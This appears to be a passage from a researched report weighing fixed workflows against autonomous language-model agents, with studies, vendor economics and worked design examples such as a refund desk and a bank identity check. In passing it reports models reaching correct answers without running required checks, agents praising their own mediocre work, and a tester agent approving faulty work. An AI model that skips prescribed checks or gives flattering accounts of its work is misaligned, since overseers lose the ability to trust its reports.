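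None of these designs exactly matches the refund chain, where code chooses the branch by checking the shop's records. A fair test would compare such a chain with an agent that had the same model and tools. The two studies with paths written by people come closest, but one compared complete systems and the other didn't include an agent.

Dennis and colleagues favour giving the model the full procedure in its prompt, while Schabert and Peters favour releasing the steps one at a time. Their findings seem to conflict mainly because they define success differently. In both studies, capable models gave more accurate answers when they could see the whole procedure. Schabert and Peters also measured whether the model had done the prescribed work, and step-by-step delivery did better on that measure, at least with the lenient threshold. A travel agency that only wants satisfied customers could reasonably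 follow Dennis and colleagues, while a bank that must prove it checked each customer would care more about Schabert and Peters' results.

Whether a procedure branches also matters. Outside control worked best on procedures with a single sequence, such as classifying dangerous goods, where it reduced the number of different orders in which GLM 5 called tools from six to one. Step-by-step delivery did worst on branching procedures, and all three procedures in the conversation tests have branches and loops.

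### What stronger models change

Schabert and Peters ran four models in both designs, which provides the clearest evidence on how a model's ability affects the value of outside control. The less reliably a model followed the written procedure by itself, the more the server improved its adherence, with gains from 19 points for Ministral down to 4 for Kimi K2.5. Only Ministral gained significantly in grounded accuracy. This makes sense because a model that can already keep track of a long procedure gains little from a server that does this for it, and loses the chance to look ahead.

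Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and some results depend on how the runs are averaged. GLM 5 lost 2.9 points of grounded accuracy when the researchers pooled all its runs, but gained 0.8 points when they gave each procedure equal weight. Dennis and colleagues also accept that smaller models might benefit from an orchestrator. Their companion paper doesn't settle this, because they never tested the small model with the whole procedure in its prompt. The tariff workflow provides only weak evidence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their main model with a smaller one, the two models chose the same six-digit code for 77.4 percent of products, but the team didn't report how often the smaller model was right.

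More capable models also took shortcuts. With the full prompt, 44 percent of Ministral's correct answers on the procedure for verifying business customers were ungrounded, as were 48 percent of Kimi K2.5's. A stronger model may be better at guessing the right answer without doing the checks.

If accuracy is the main concern, buying a stronger model may be better than adding outside control. Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much as the full prompt in these trials. Schabert and Peters note that, with this control, Kimi K2.5 cost about 3.5 times as much per grounded answer as Ministral. But Kimi was accurate without the control. For 1,000 tasks, Ministral with step-by-step delivery would cost about 10 dollars and give 675 grounded answers, while Kimi with the full prompt would cost about 21 dollars and give 855. Each additional grounded answer would cost about six cents, far less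 than paying a clerk to correct a mistake.

Stronger models can also improve fixed workflows, because they write better programs. In the *AgentOrch* tests, Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning scored about 60 percent using a workflow it had written beforehand, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 51 percent as an agent. A shop that handles thousands of similar refunds could have a strong model draft the program and a developer correct it, then run it with a cheap model that only reads the messages and writes the replies.

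## What companies deploy and whether commercial pressure undercut the advice

In the systems that researchers examined in 2025, companies using language models for real work mostly kept the main steps in code. People have since started to let coding agents work alone for longer. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from long agent runs, but that alone doesn't show that commercial pressure drew developers away from the 2024 advice.

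### Systems in production in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with the teams behind 20 systems in regular or trial use and a survey of the developers of 86 such systems, both conducted between April and November 2025. In 16 of the 20 systems covered by the interviews, the team had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system, which helps clinicians obtain approval from health insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. The model decides how to complete each task, so the system is a hybrid in which an agent works inside the steps of a fixed workflow.

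Only one team let its agent explore without constraints. That agent runs in a sandbox, and its work has to pass strict automated checks.

Sixty developers answered a survey question about supervision. In 68 percent of their systems, fewer than 10 steps run before a person has to intervene ("at most 10" in the paper's abstract), and in 47 percent, fewer than 5 do. These figures don't show who chooses the steps. An agent that chooses its own actions but stops for approval after the fourth would count as closely supervised, while the refund chain pays clear claims without anyone's approval.

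The teams also limited what their systems could do. One agent investigates faults in live software but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Systems that serve outside customers had the tightest limits, such as fixed sequences of actions and required human approval at critical steps. Several teams released their systems to employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and experts were close by.

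Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network, then expanded beyond it. They recruited survey respondents at events about agents, through an online course and on social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and some companies don't allow interviews. Even a random sample of 60 would give the 68 percent figure a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. The researchers present the results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each design is.

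The survey also went to people who build agents. A company whose system is a chain of two model calls may not have thought the questions applied to it, so fixed workflows are probably more common among all systems built on language models than these figures suggest.

### Longer runs in 2026

Most of the newer figures come from companies that sell agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by its user. The median hardly changed from about 45 seconds, but the longest runs grew much longer. The duration exceeded by one run in a thousand rose from about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then fell slightly as many new users joined.

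By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of runs compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

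Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it. The figures leave out runs that don't involve a conversation with a user. Anthropic says these runs are a substantial share of all use, and they are probably the ones people watch least.

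OpenAI's data suggest faster growth. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. OpenAI employed or paid all six researchers. The task-length measure covers only what users asked for, not how long the agent ran or whether it succeeded.

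Inside OpenAI, agents working without help completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 percent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that agents' daily working time per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days, which was possible because more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. People still limit how fast the work gets done, though. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that agents spent 80 percent of session time waiting for a person to respond.

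Other businesses seem to be further from unattended work. Economists at Ramp, a company that issues corporate credit cards, reasoned that agents working alone would keep running at weekends. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that they found Sunday's share of weekly token use had fallen from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Card transactions followed nearly the same pattern, with 6.5 percent on Sundays. Even use across the week would put 14.3 percent on each day. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

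Unattended work may have grown even though Sunday's share of use fell. If weekly token use grew by more than 56 percent over that period, which is likely, Sunday use grew too. Weekday use also includes unattended work, such as an agent that somebody starts on Tuesday morning and leaves alone until evening. But the data make it hard to believe that most business use already runs around the clock.

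### What vendors earn from longer runs

For commercial pressure to have undercut the advice, four things would have to be true: vendors earn more when models choose the steps, their products moved in that direction after December 2024, developers followed the products instead of the advice, and the financial incentive explains the change better than improvements in the models do.

A vendor that charges by the token does earn more from an agent than from a workflow on the same task. Suppose the refund agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and the customer's message, and each turn adds 500 tokens to the history. The model reads the whole history again in every turn, so over *n* turns it reads this many tokens:

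2,000*n* + 500 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The agent's twelve turns use 57,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 for a workflow that makes two calls of 2,000 tokens each. Providers often discount repeated text, so the bill grows more slowly than the token count, but the agent still costs several times as much.

This matters a great deal to Anthropic. Its *Form S-1* (2026), filed that October, is the document that American companies publish before they first sell shares to the public. According to Freedom Bunker, it puts metered use at 13.1 billion of the 16.3 billion dollars that Anthropic earned in the first half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company kept 85 cents of each dollar after the cost of running its models for customers, and 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. Additional use is therefore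 profitable on average. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) reports that existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier, though this figure doesn't distinguish agents from workflows or plain chat.

Under a flat subscription, the vendor has the opposite incentive, because it pays for every extra turn. ITmedia's *「AIエージェントに開発を任せ切れない」 “見えない実行コスト”が自律性を妨げる* reports that the main vendors of coding agents are moving to usage-based pricing. The article draws on a survey of 2,063 developers by the research company SlashData, which points out that this pricing shifts the risk of an expensive run from the vendor to the developer. In the survey, 34 percent said they limit an agent's autonomy because they can't estimate a task's cost beforehand, and only 7 percent said that nothing limits it.

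A shortage of computing power also weakens the incentive. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded the capacity available to it. If a company can already sell all its capacity, a customer who switches from a workflow to an agent mostly uses capacity that another customer would have paid for. Anthropic would then gain more from raising its price per token than from making each task longer.

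The incentive may grow once the new capacity arrives. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest supply contracts will cost an average of 103 billion dollars a year after delivery, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could squeeze the company's margins if demand slows. That risk would be a strong reason to encourage heavy use in 2027, but it does less to explain why Anthropic changed its advice in March 2026, when capacity was short.

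Investors and analysts disagree about the direction of the commercial pressure on Anthropic. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects more agents and more steps to increase the tokens used per task and Anthropic's revenue. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that public investors will push the company to make Claude Code cheaper to run, even if that means fewer new abilities. Both are forecasts about behaviour and are not evidence of what Anthropic's managers intended.

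Forrester's point about the buyers has some support. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies alarmed by their AI bills and cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 firms, in which 40 percent reported cost savings from AI of less than 10 percent. Anthropic has since lowered the cost of a typical task. Ramp's customers used more tokens as prices fell, but their total token spending grew by only 1.5 percent across August and September 2026, and their spending with Anthropic fell by 13 percent in September. Lower prices can therefore hold back a vendor's revenue, at least for a while, even when customers use its models more.

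### What vendors launched

The products moved toward autonomy. OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025, the same month as its practical guide to building agents. Anthropic launched its multi-agent Research feature that year and began hosting customers' agents in April 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic published its guide to agents that run indefinitely.

Features within these products moved in the same direction. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists commands in Claude Code that give the agent a goal, repeat a task in a loop, run it in the background or start it on a schedule. Codex has similar functions. A developer can use a schedule and a list of open tasks to keep an agent working, and step in only when something fails.

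However, the move toward agents was already under way when the advice appeared. In October 2024, two months before the guide, Anthropic published a post about developing a model that could operate a computer. The guide itself describes an agent that the company had built for software repair. Building these agents was consistent with the guide's advice to show restraint, because the guide recommended agents for open-ended work such as coding.

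The vendors also added controls. Osmani's list includes sandboxes, checkpoints, code reviews and hooks, which run a developer's own code at set points in the agent's work. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and a company that wanted only to sell as many tokens as possible would have little reason to design it that way, since every pause gives the user a chance to stop. Most of these controls limit or check an agent that chooses its own steps, rather than replacing it with a fixed workflow.

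### What developers did with the advice

The 16 structured systems in the study by Pan and colleagues suggest that developers did not follow the products over the advice. If they had, agents should have spread to tasks with foreseeable steps. Most of the interviewed teams had also written their own software instead of using a framework, which agrees with the 2024 guide. But they may never have read it. Their stated reasons were control, reliability and the need to fit the system into existing software, and experienced engineers could have reached the same design without anyone's advice.

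The growth of coding agents is also consistent with the advice. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled on its public API. That figure may overstate coding's share of systems, because one coding task can involve dozens of file edits, while a refund involves four or five calls. But if agents are concentrated in coding, developers are using them mainly where Schluntz and Zhang recommended them.

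Among the surveyed developers who had compared their system with an alternative for the same job, 83 percent preferred the agent. This does not show a preference for agents over workflows, because the alternatives were ordinary software and human labour, and many of the preferred "agents" presumably followed a structured sequence.

Pan and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2025, before Anthropic reversed its advice and before most of the growth in Codex, so practice outside coding may have changed since then. Finding out would require repeating the survey and asking each team whether it could have listed its agent's steps beforehand. The answers would separate agents that the task requires from those that a workflow could replace.

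### Salesforce's return to scripts

The early version of Salesforce's Agentforce is better evidence that a vendor can steer its customers away from fixed workflows. Salesforce now says that a model made every decision in that version, from interpreting the request to choosing the next action, and that developers couldn't enforce a sequence. Even a simple exchange took at least three model calls. A shop that built its refund desk on this product would have ended up with an autonomous agent, even if the shop already knew the steps for handling a refund.

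Salesforce changed course in October 2025 with Agent Script, a language that lets developers mix coded steps with prompts. *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) gives order refunds as an example of a task that must follow strict, sequential steps. The new version of Agentforce became generally available in February 2026. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, the software hides the tool that moves the money until code has checked the account details, the amount and the transfer limit. Salesforce now advises system designers that "the default position should be deterministic", with the model handling only what needs judgement or natural language.

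Scripts can fail too. If the condition that reveals a tool is still true after the tool has run, the model may call the tool again, which at the refund desk could cause a second payment. Salesforce recommends having code make the condition false after the first use. It also warns that one display setting ends the agent's loop early, which skips any checks the developer placed after the model's answer.

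Salesforce says it made the change because customers wanted more reliability for valuable tasks. The Information reported that executives had started telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, Sanjna Parulekar, a marketing executive, said confidence in the models had been higher a year earlier. She blamed the decline on the models' randomness and tendency to ignore instructions.

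Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, denies that the company has lost trust in the models. In *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Morgan quotes him as saying that 90 percent consistency is "not okay" in finance or healthcare, and that models reason less consistently as processes become more complex. He and Parulekar describe the change differently but agree on the technical problem. In *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025), Salesforce also insists that adding fixed logic is a step forward for AI. It gives no failure rates for the old and new versions, so the change is better evidence of what customers would pay for than of how much the scripts helped.

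Scripts can also save the vendor money. *AI agents at Dreamforce 2026* (Knight, 2026) reports that Salesforce now ties the price of its agents to business results. A vendor that earns a fixed sum for each settled refund, for example, pays for every unnecessary model call itself. Salesforce has also trained its own model, Koa, which it claims uses fewer tokens per task, according to *From new AI CRM model to Air India team-up* (The Indian Express, 2026).

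But Salesforce hasn't abandoned autonomous agents. ITPro's *Salesforce targets a sweet escape from the old school UI* (2026) describes AIforce, a service that lets agents from Anthropic and OpenAI use the data and workflows that companies keep with Salesforce. ITPro's reporter suspects that Salesforce is partly protecting itself against a decline in traditional business software. The arrangement also makes sense for reliability, because an outside agent can decide what to request while Salesforce's coded rules still control how the request is carried out.

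Zafin, which sells software to banks, made a similar choice. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing software. Code fixes the order of the steps and the approval gates, while an agent chooses its own approach within each step. People can review the work at the start, after planning and at the end. The company tried the system on 49 real feature requests, and the developers and their supervisors estimated that it saved 38 percent of the effort on one product and 76 percent on another. All six researchers work for Zafin, and the study had no comparison group. Nobody tested whether a freer agent would have saved more or less effort.

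### Money, better models or easier checking

Better models explain at least part of the growth in autonomy, since people have good reason to check less often when they find fewer mistakes. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. OpenAI's figures for research tasks show a similar improvement, although the staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

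Anthropic itself doubts that better models fully explain why the longest Claude Code runs have grown longer. The increase was steady rather than jumping with each new model, so Anthropic suggests that users also gained trust, tried more ambitious tasks and benefited from product improvements. It concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. This is plausible, but a steady trend is weak evidence against the influence of new models, because users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

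Users also seem to want delegation for its own sake. The experienced users of Claude Code who turned off approvals did so by choice, though people who liked working that way may have been more likely to reach 750 sessions. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's members or 30 percent of its computing power, according to the Russian article. The respondents work for the company that makes the agents and the question was hypothetical, but they use the agents daily.

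Coding also suits agents because software can check the result. Pan and colleagues found that coding agents were unusual in getting fast, automatic feedback from compilers and tests. A team that builds an agent for insurance might learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval. If easy checking allows more autonomy, agents should spread first in coding, as they have.

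Commercial pressure would also have led vendors to start with coding, so that choice doesn't show whether they followed the money or the technical evidence. Coding agents use large numbers of tokens, and the median OpenAI researcher used about 2,400 dollars' worth a day in October 2026 at customer prices. Companies spend far less on other users. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that users of Anthropic's enterprise product who don't code average less than 75 dollars a month.

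Companies' advice is slightly more informative, because it varies between companies with similar interests. Google Cloud also charges for the use of models, yet in 2026 it told developers to consider predefined steps first. Anthropic's October advice to merge subagents into one agent should reduce how many tokens a customer buys for each task. An interest in selling tokens can't by itself explain either recommendation, though Anthropic may well expect cheaper agents to keep customers who would otherwise leave.

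Anthropic may also have commercial reasons for autonomy that have little to do with selling tokens. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's long IPO filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it can't. But the first of the filing's 88 risk factors for investors is that Anthropic's models have behaved in unintended or autonomous ways and may do so again, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

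Commercial pressure and better models are not fully separate causes of greater autonomy. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least 5.9 billion dollars on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, and the prospect of selling agents presumably helped to attract that money. Commercial pressure could therefore have led to more autonomy by paying for models good enough to justify it. It would then have made the 2024 advice out of date for some tasks, rather than persuading developers to ignore advice that was still right.

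The case that sales undercut the advice is strongest for products like the early Agentforce, which gave customers an agent even for processes whose steps they already knew. Customers' demand for reliability then helped bring the scripts back. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the revenue figures show a motive to promote autonomy, but they don't show that it changed the companies' advice.

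## Choosing a design for one task and changing it later

The choice of design for a task depends mostly on six questions. An early answer can make the later questions unnecessary, but the consequences of a wrong action and the need for proof can override the other answers.

### Six questions about the task

1. Can one model call do it? If it can, the developer needs neither a workflow nor an agent.
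2. Can somebody list the steps before the run? One way to find out is to have a person who does the job write the steps down, then work through 100 old cases using only that list. If the list is enough for most cases, that speaks for a fixed workflow. If each step depends on what the previous one turned up, that speaks for an agent.
3. What share of cases falls outside the list? If the share is small and the code can recognise those cases, a workflow can pass them to a person. A large share speaks for an agent, at least for the cases that don't fit.
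4. Can anyone check the result cheaply? A quick, reliable check speaks for an agent, because a failed attempt costs little more than another run. If mistakes come to light only months later, that speaks for a fixed path.
5. What does a wrong action cost, and can anyone undo it? An agent can act freely where mistakes are cheap and reversible. An expensive or irreversible action needs a coded check or a person's approval, in either design.
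6. Must someone later prove which steps the system ran? If so, code should run those steps.

Anthropic now recommends a trial with a single agent as a first step. Such a trial quickly shows which steps real cases need, but it reveals little about how much damage a rare mistake would do or what an auditor will ask for.

A check that is easy to run also has to come from outside the model that did the work. In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described agents that built whole applications and confidently praised their own mediocre results. The engineer added a separate agent as a tester, but in early runs it found real faults and approved the work anyway. The engineer had to revise its prompt several times before its verdicts were reasonable. Test suites and database queries don't need this kind of tuning to be strict.

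Approval by a person need not be permanent. OpenAI suggests it for actions such as large refunds until the agent has earned more confidence.

### Pricing the refund desk

Suppose a handover to a clerk costs the shop 4 dollars, and a wrong outcome costs 60 dollars in lost money, complaints and repair work. In the earlier invented example, the workflow passed 15 percent of requests to a clerk and got 2.5 percent wrong, while the agent passed none on and got 7.0 percent wrong. If clerks make no mistakes, the average request costs this much before model fees:

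workflow: 0.15 × $4 + 0.0252 × $60 = $2.11

agent: 0.0697 × $60 = $4.18

On 100 requests, the agent saves 60 dollars of clerks' time but makes about 4.45 more mistakes, so it is the cheaper design if a mistake costs less than about 13.50 dollars. If a mistake costs 60 dollars, the shop would do better to send every request to a clerk, at 4 dollars per request, than to use this agent.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The mixed design runs the workflow on ordinary requests and gives the unusual ones to an agent instead of a clerk.

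| Assumption changed | Workflow | Agent | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.11 | $4.18 | $2.14 |
| A wrong outcome costs $30 | $1.36 | $2.09 | $1.07 |
| A wrong outcome costs $10 | $0.85 | $0.70 | $0.36 |
| A handover costs $20 | $4.51 | $4.18 | $2.14 |
| The workflow misses 30% of unusual requests and gets them wrong | $4.63 | $4.18 | $4.65 |
| The agent repairs 90% of its errors instead of 70% | $2.11 | $1.42 | $1.73 |

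The mixed design does well because it sends only 15 percent of requests to the agent, which makes more mistakes than the workflow. It costs less than the plain workflow as long as a mistake costs less than about 57 dollars. That figure assumes the agent handles unusual requests as well as ordinary ones. If it got only 70 percent of the unusual ones right, the limit would fall to about 13 dollars.

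Missed requests are the most worrying of these changes because when the workflow mistakes an unusual request for an ordinary one, its log shows a normal run. The workflow loses its advantage over the agent once it misses about a quarter of the unusual requests. The shop can estimate this share by having a clerk reread a few hundred cases that the workflow settled by itself.

In the last row, only the agent improves. If a better model also raised the workflow's repair rate to 90 percent, the workflow would cost 1.11 dollars and again be cheaper than the agent.

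### Fixing a bug

Suppose a software team has a good test suite and wants a system that fixes bugs. One model call is rarely enough, because the model has to find the faulty code first. The team can name the stages (find the fault, reproduce it, edit the code, run the tests) but can't predict which files or how many attempts a bug will involve, so almost no bug would follow a detailed list of steps. The tests check a fix within minutes. If the agent works on a separate copy of the code, the team can delete a bad edit. Usually nobody has to prove how the model found the fault.

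These answers favour an agent in a sandbox, with a person reviewing each change before it goes into the product. They also depend on how much of the software the tests cover. If the tests cover only half, the agent can break the other half and still pass, so the reviewer has to do the checking, which takes more effort.

The choice also depends on the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists results on SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-4o, the fixed Agentless pipeline solved 38.8 percent of the problems and an agent called SWE-agent solved 23.2 percent. With Claude Opus 4.7, a minimal agent solved 82.0 percent. Here too, the higher score comes with both a better model and a freer design. A team that has to use a weak model might still do better with fixed phases.

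### Checking an identity

Suppose a bank wants to check the identity of everyone who opens an account, and a regulator may ask years later what it did for a particular customer. The steps are easy to list because the bank already has to write them down. They include reading the identity document, confirming the address and searching the sanctions lists. The bank's staff can handle applicants who don't fit these steps, such as people who have recently changed their name. The result is hard to check, because a fraudster whom the bank accepts looks like any other customer until the money is gone, and closing the account then doesn't recover it.

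The answers would favour a workflow even if there were no regulator. Code should start each check, store the result and block the account from opening if any result is missing. A model can read the scanned passport and compare addresses that are written differently.

An agent with a good log would be a weaker solution. Anthropic describes a design that keeps the record of a run outside the harness, so that the record survives a crash. An auditor could use a log like that to see what the agent did in every past run. But if the agent skipped the sanctions search in one run in 200, the log would only be evidence of the bank's failure.

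The agent's report is even weaker evidence. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that audit medical records, scores the investigation separately from the verdict and counts an agent's claim about its method only if the claim matches the trace. The bank also needs to score the two separately, because Schabert and Peters often saw models verify business customers correctly without running the checks.

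The bank also has to define for itself what counts as a complete check. For two branching procedures in their study, Schabert and Peters estimated which tools a run should use based on the tools most correct runs had used. That is a reasonable way to score a benchmark, but a regulator is unlikely to accept the model's usual behavior as a standard.

### An agent inside a fixed path

One step of the identity check could still use an agent. If the name on the passport differs from the name on the application, an agent could search public registers for a marriage or another explanation, which might take two searches or nine. The bank would limit the agent to, say, ten turns and give it read-only tools, so it could not open the account or mark the check as passed. The agent would return the documents it found, code would file them, and a member of staff would decide.

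Anthropic compares this arrangement to an assembly line, where skilled workers make decisions at each station but someone designed the overall flow beforehand. The bug fixer also has a fixed outer path. Code makes the copy, runs the tests and waits for the reviewer, whatever the agent does in between. Both designs are therefore mixed, but the agent does nearly all of the work on the bug and very little on the identity check.

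A mixed design goes wrong most easily where the agent's result enters the fixed path. If the agent returned "name change confirmed" instead of the documents, and the code treated that as a passed check, the bank would be relying on the agent's judgement for a decision it had not meant to delegate.

### Turning repeated runs into code

The answers can change after launch. A shop that couldn't list its steps in January may have 5,000 traces by June, most of which follow the same path. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft Azure Networking that turns such paths into code and handles tens of thousands of incidents a month.

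When a new kind of incident occurs, an agent investigates. It can read data freely, but a person approves every change it wants to make. If the repair works, software extracts the path from the trace: the order of the tool calls, the conditions behind each branch, and the values that differ between incidents, such as device names. Later incidents of the same kind reuse this template. It can then move through two further stages:

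| Stage | What the model does | Main conditions for entering the stage | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses the steps within set limits | None, since every new kind of incident starts here | 10,000–50,000 |
| Hybrid | Interprets or classifies at certain steps | 10 successful runs, no safety violations, the same action sequence in at least 90% of runs | 1,000–5,000 |
| Code only | Nothing | 50 successful hybrid runs, at least 99% consistent classifications, human review of the logic | 0 |

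Each path also has to pass tests that the system generates from successful traces. If a coded path fails, violates a safety rule or stops passing its tests, the system moves it back automatically. A path gains trust through its own record, so a more capable model doesn't get extra freedom.

Over eight months, the share of runs that used only code rose from zero to about 45 percent. By the end, 30 percent were hybrid and the agent handled the remaining 25 percent. The cost per incident fell by more than 70 percent while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending must have fallen by about 40 percent or more. The saving per incident is plausible, because the change in the mix of runs alone would cut tokens per incident by 72 percent if each type of run used the middle of its token range.

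Malik acknowledges that the figures come from one organisation, not a controlled comparison. Cheaper models could have produced part of the saving. He also argues that every promotion preserves or improves safety, because people can inspect code in advance and it does the same thing every time. This is a good argument for reproducibility, but if the code contains a wrong rule, it will apply that rule every time too.

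The thresholds are low for a system that pays out money. At 95 percent confidence, ten clean runs rule out only failure rates above 26 percent, and 50 clean runs rule out only rates above about 6 percent. A network team that approves the agent's changes by hand may accept that uncertainty at first, but a shop that refunds customers automatically should wait for several hundred runs.

Coded paths also fail when something they depend on changes. In Malik's system, a firmware update altered the format of a command's output, and the code that read it failed. The system moved the path back to the hybrid stage, where the model could read the new format, and promoted it again after a series of clean runs. That failure was easy to detect, but if the update had swapped two columns of numbers, the code might have read the wrong one without raising an error.

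Another difficulty is that a trace mixes necessary steps with accidental ones. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) treats one call as dependent on another only if it uses a value that no other source could have supplied. For example, a refund depends on the order search if the order number could only have come from that search. In a set of travel dialogues, 93 percent of the dependencies found by a simple program based on this rule were real, compared with 58 percent of those found by assuming that each call depends on the one just before it.

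El Yadouni and Li then compiled a workflow for a simulated task, requesting money through the payment app Venmo. The agent had made 34 calls in three runs, and the compiled workflow needed 11. To test the method on unfamiliar cases, they built a version from each pair of runs and tried it on the third. These versions passed 15 of 21 checks. All six failures came from one case, in which the recipient appeared only in the phone's contacts. The agent hadn't looked there in either of the other two runs, so the workflow stopped without sending a request.

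The compiler rejected a second task, changing a music playlist, because the traces didn't show whether the agent had added or removed songs. That caution is encouraging, but two tasks are too few to show how often the method works. The researchers also wrote some of the code for the Venmo test by hand and didn't measure what compiling costs.

El Yadouni and Li withdrew an earlier claim that the Venmo workflow needed both ways of finding a recipient, after finding that the phone's contacts would have been enough in all three cases. Traces record what an agent did, but not what else would have worked or why a step matters. At the refund desk, for example, no later call uses a value from the policy document, so software that looked only at the flow of data could discard the policy check as a wasted lookup. The compiler has a separate label for steps that a policy requires, and a person should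 confirm that it has used the label correctly.

A shop should consider moving a path into code when most requests of one type follow the same sequence of steps, the model's answer at a step rarely varies, and routine cases account for most of the cost. If handovers or corrections then increase, the path probably no longer fits the requests.

### Removing steps that a better model doesn't need

Structure can also stay in a system after it stops being useful. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tests this on machine learning engineering, where a system has to build a model that predicts well on hidden data. Many such systems add search procedures and teams of agents to a language model. The researchers, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, added these parts one at a time while keeping the language model, hardware and time limit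 the same.

Letting the model read files and run code made by far the largest difference. Once it could do both, four strategies for searching through possible solutions gave nearly the same results. On 14 tasks, a single agent session earned a medal by the standards of the human leaderboard in 55.7 percent of cases. The rate was 45.2 percent when the agent was encouraged to delegate work to subagents, and 33.3 percent for three parallel agents that could message one another. The single session also matched or beat four elaborate published systems with every leading model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of those systems was ahead on average, though the difference could be due to chance.

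These results support removing parts that tell a capable model how to search. They don't apply to approval steps or payment limits, which the benchmark doesn't require.

A developer who wants to simplify a system should remove one part at a time. The Anthropic engineer who built whole applications began by removing several parts at once. The results got worse, and the engineer had trouble telling which part had mattered, so went back to testing parts separately. Claude Opus 4.5 had needed a structure that made it build one feature at a time, but Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours without it.

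The engineer kept the planner because without it the model built applications with fewer features. They also kept the tester, although it was worth using only on tasks at the edge of the model's ability. In a music program, the tester found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. These are informed observations rather than measurements, because the engineer judged a handful of applications by hand.

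Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent’s tools* (2025) makes a bolder claim on less evidence. The web hosting company had an internal agent that answered questions about its data. Its developers were spending more time maintaining the structure around the agent than improving the agent itself. They replaced most of its 17 tools with one that runs any command in a sandbox. The agent then answered all five test questions instead of four, in less than a third of the time. One extra success could easily be chance, and Vercel says the change worked only because its data was already well documented. At the refund desk, replacing four narrow tools with a command line would shorten the code but greatly increase the harm the agent could do.

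It helps to record why each part of a system is there. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), parts that make up for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve, but the need for parts that separate roles or limit what each agent reads doesn't obviously depend on the model's strength. *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026), a study of three agent harnesses, found that one project removed structure while another added session records and ways to recover from crashes. Long runs need session records however good the model is.

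Steps that rarely change the result can probably be removed, as can extra model calls that only choose the next step. In Dennis and colleagues' simulated insurance conversations, the orchestrator needed 17.3 model calls per conversation, compared with 10 when the model had the whole procedure in its prompt. A shop that moved its procedure from an orchestrator into the prompt would still have to test whether its agent ran every required check.

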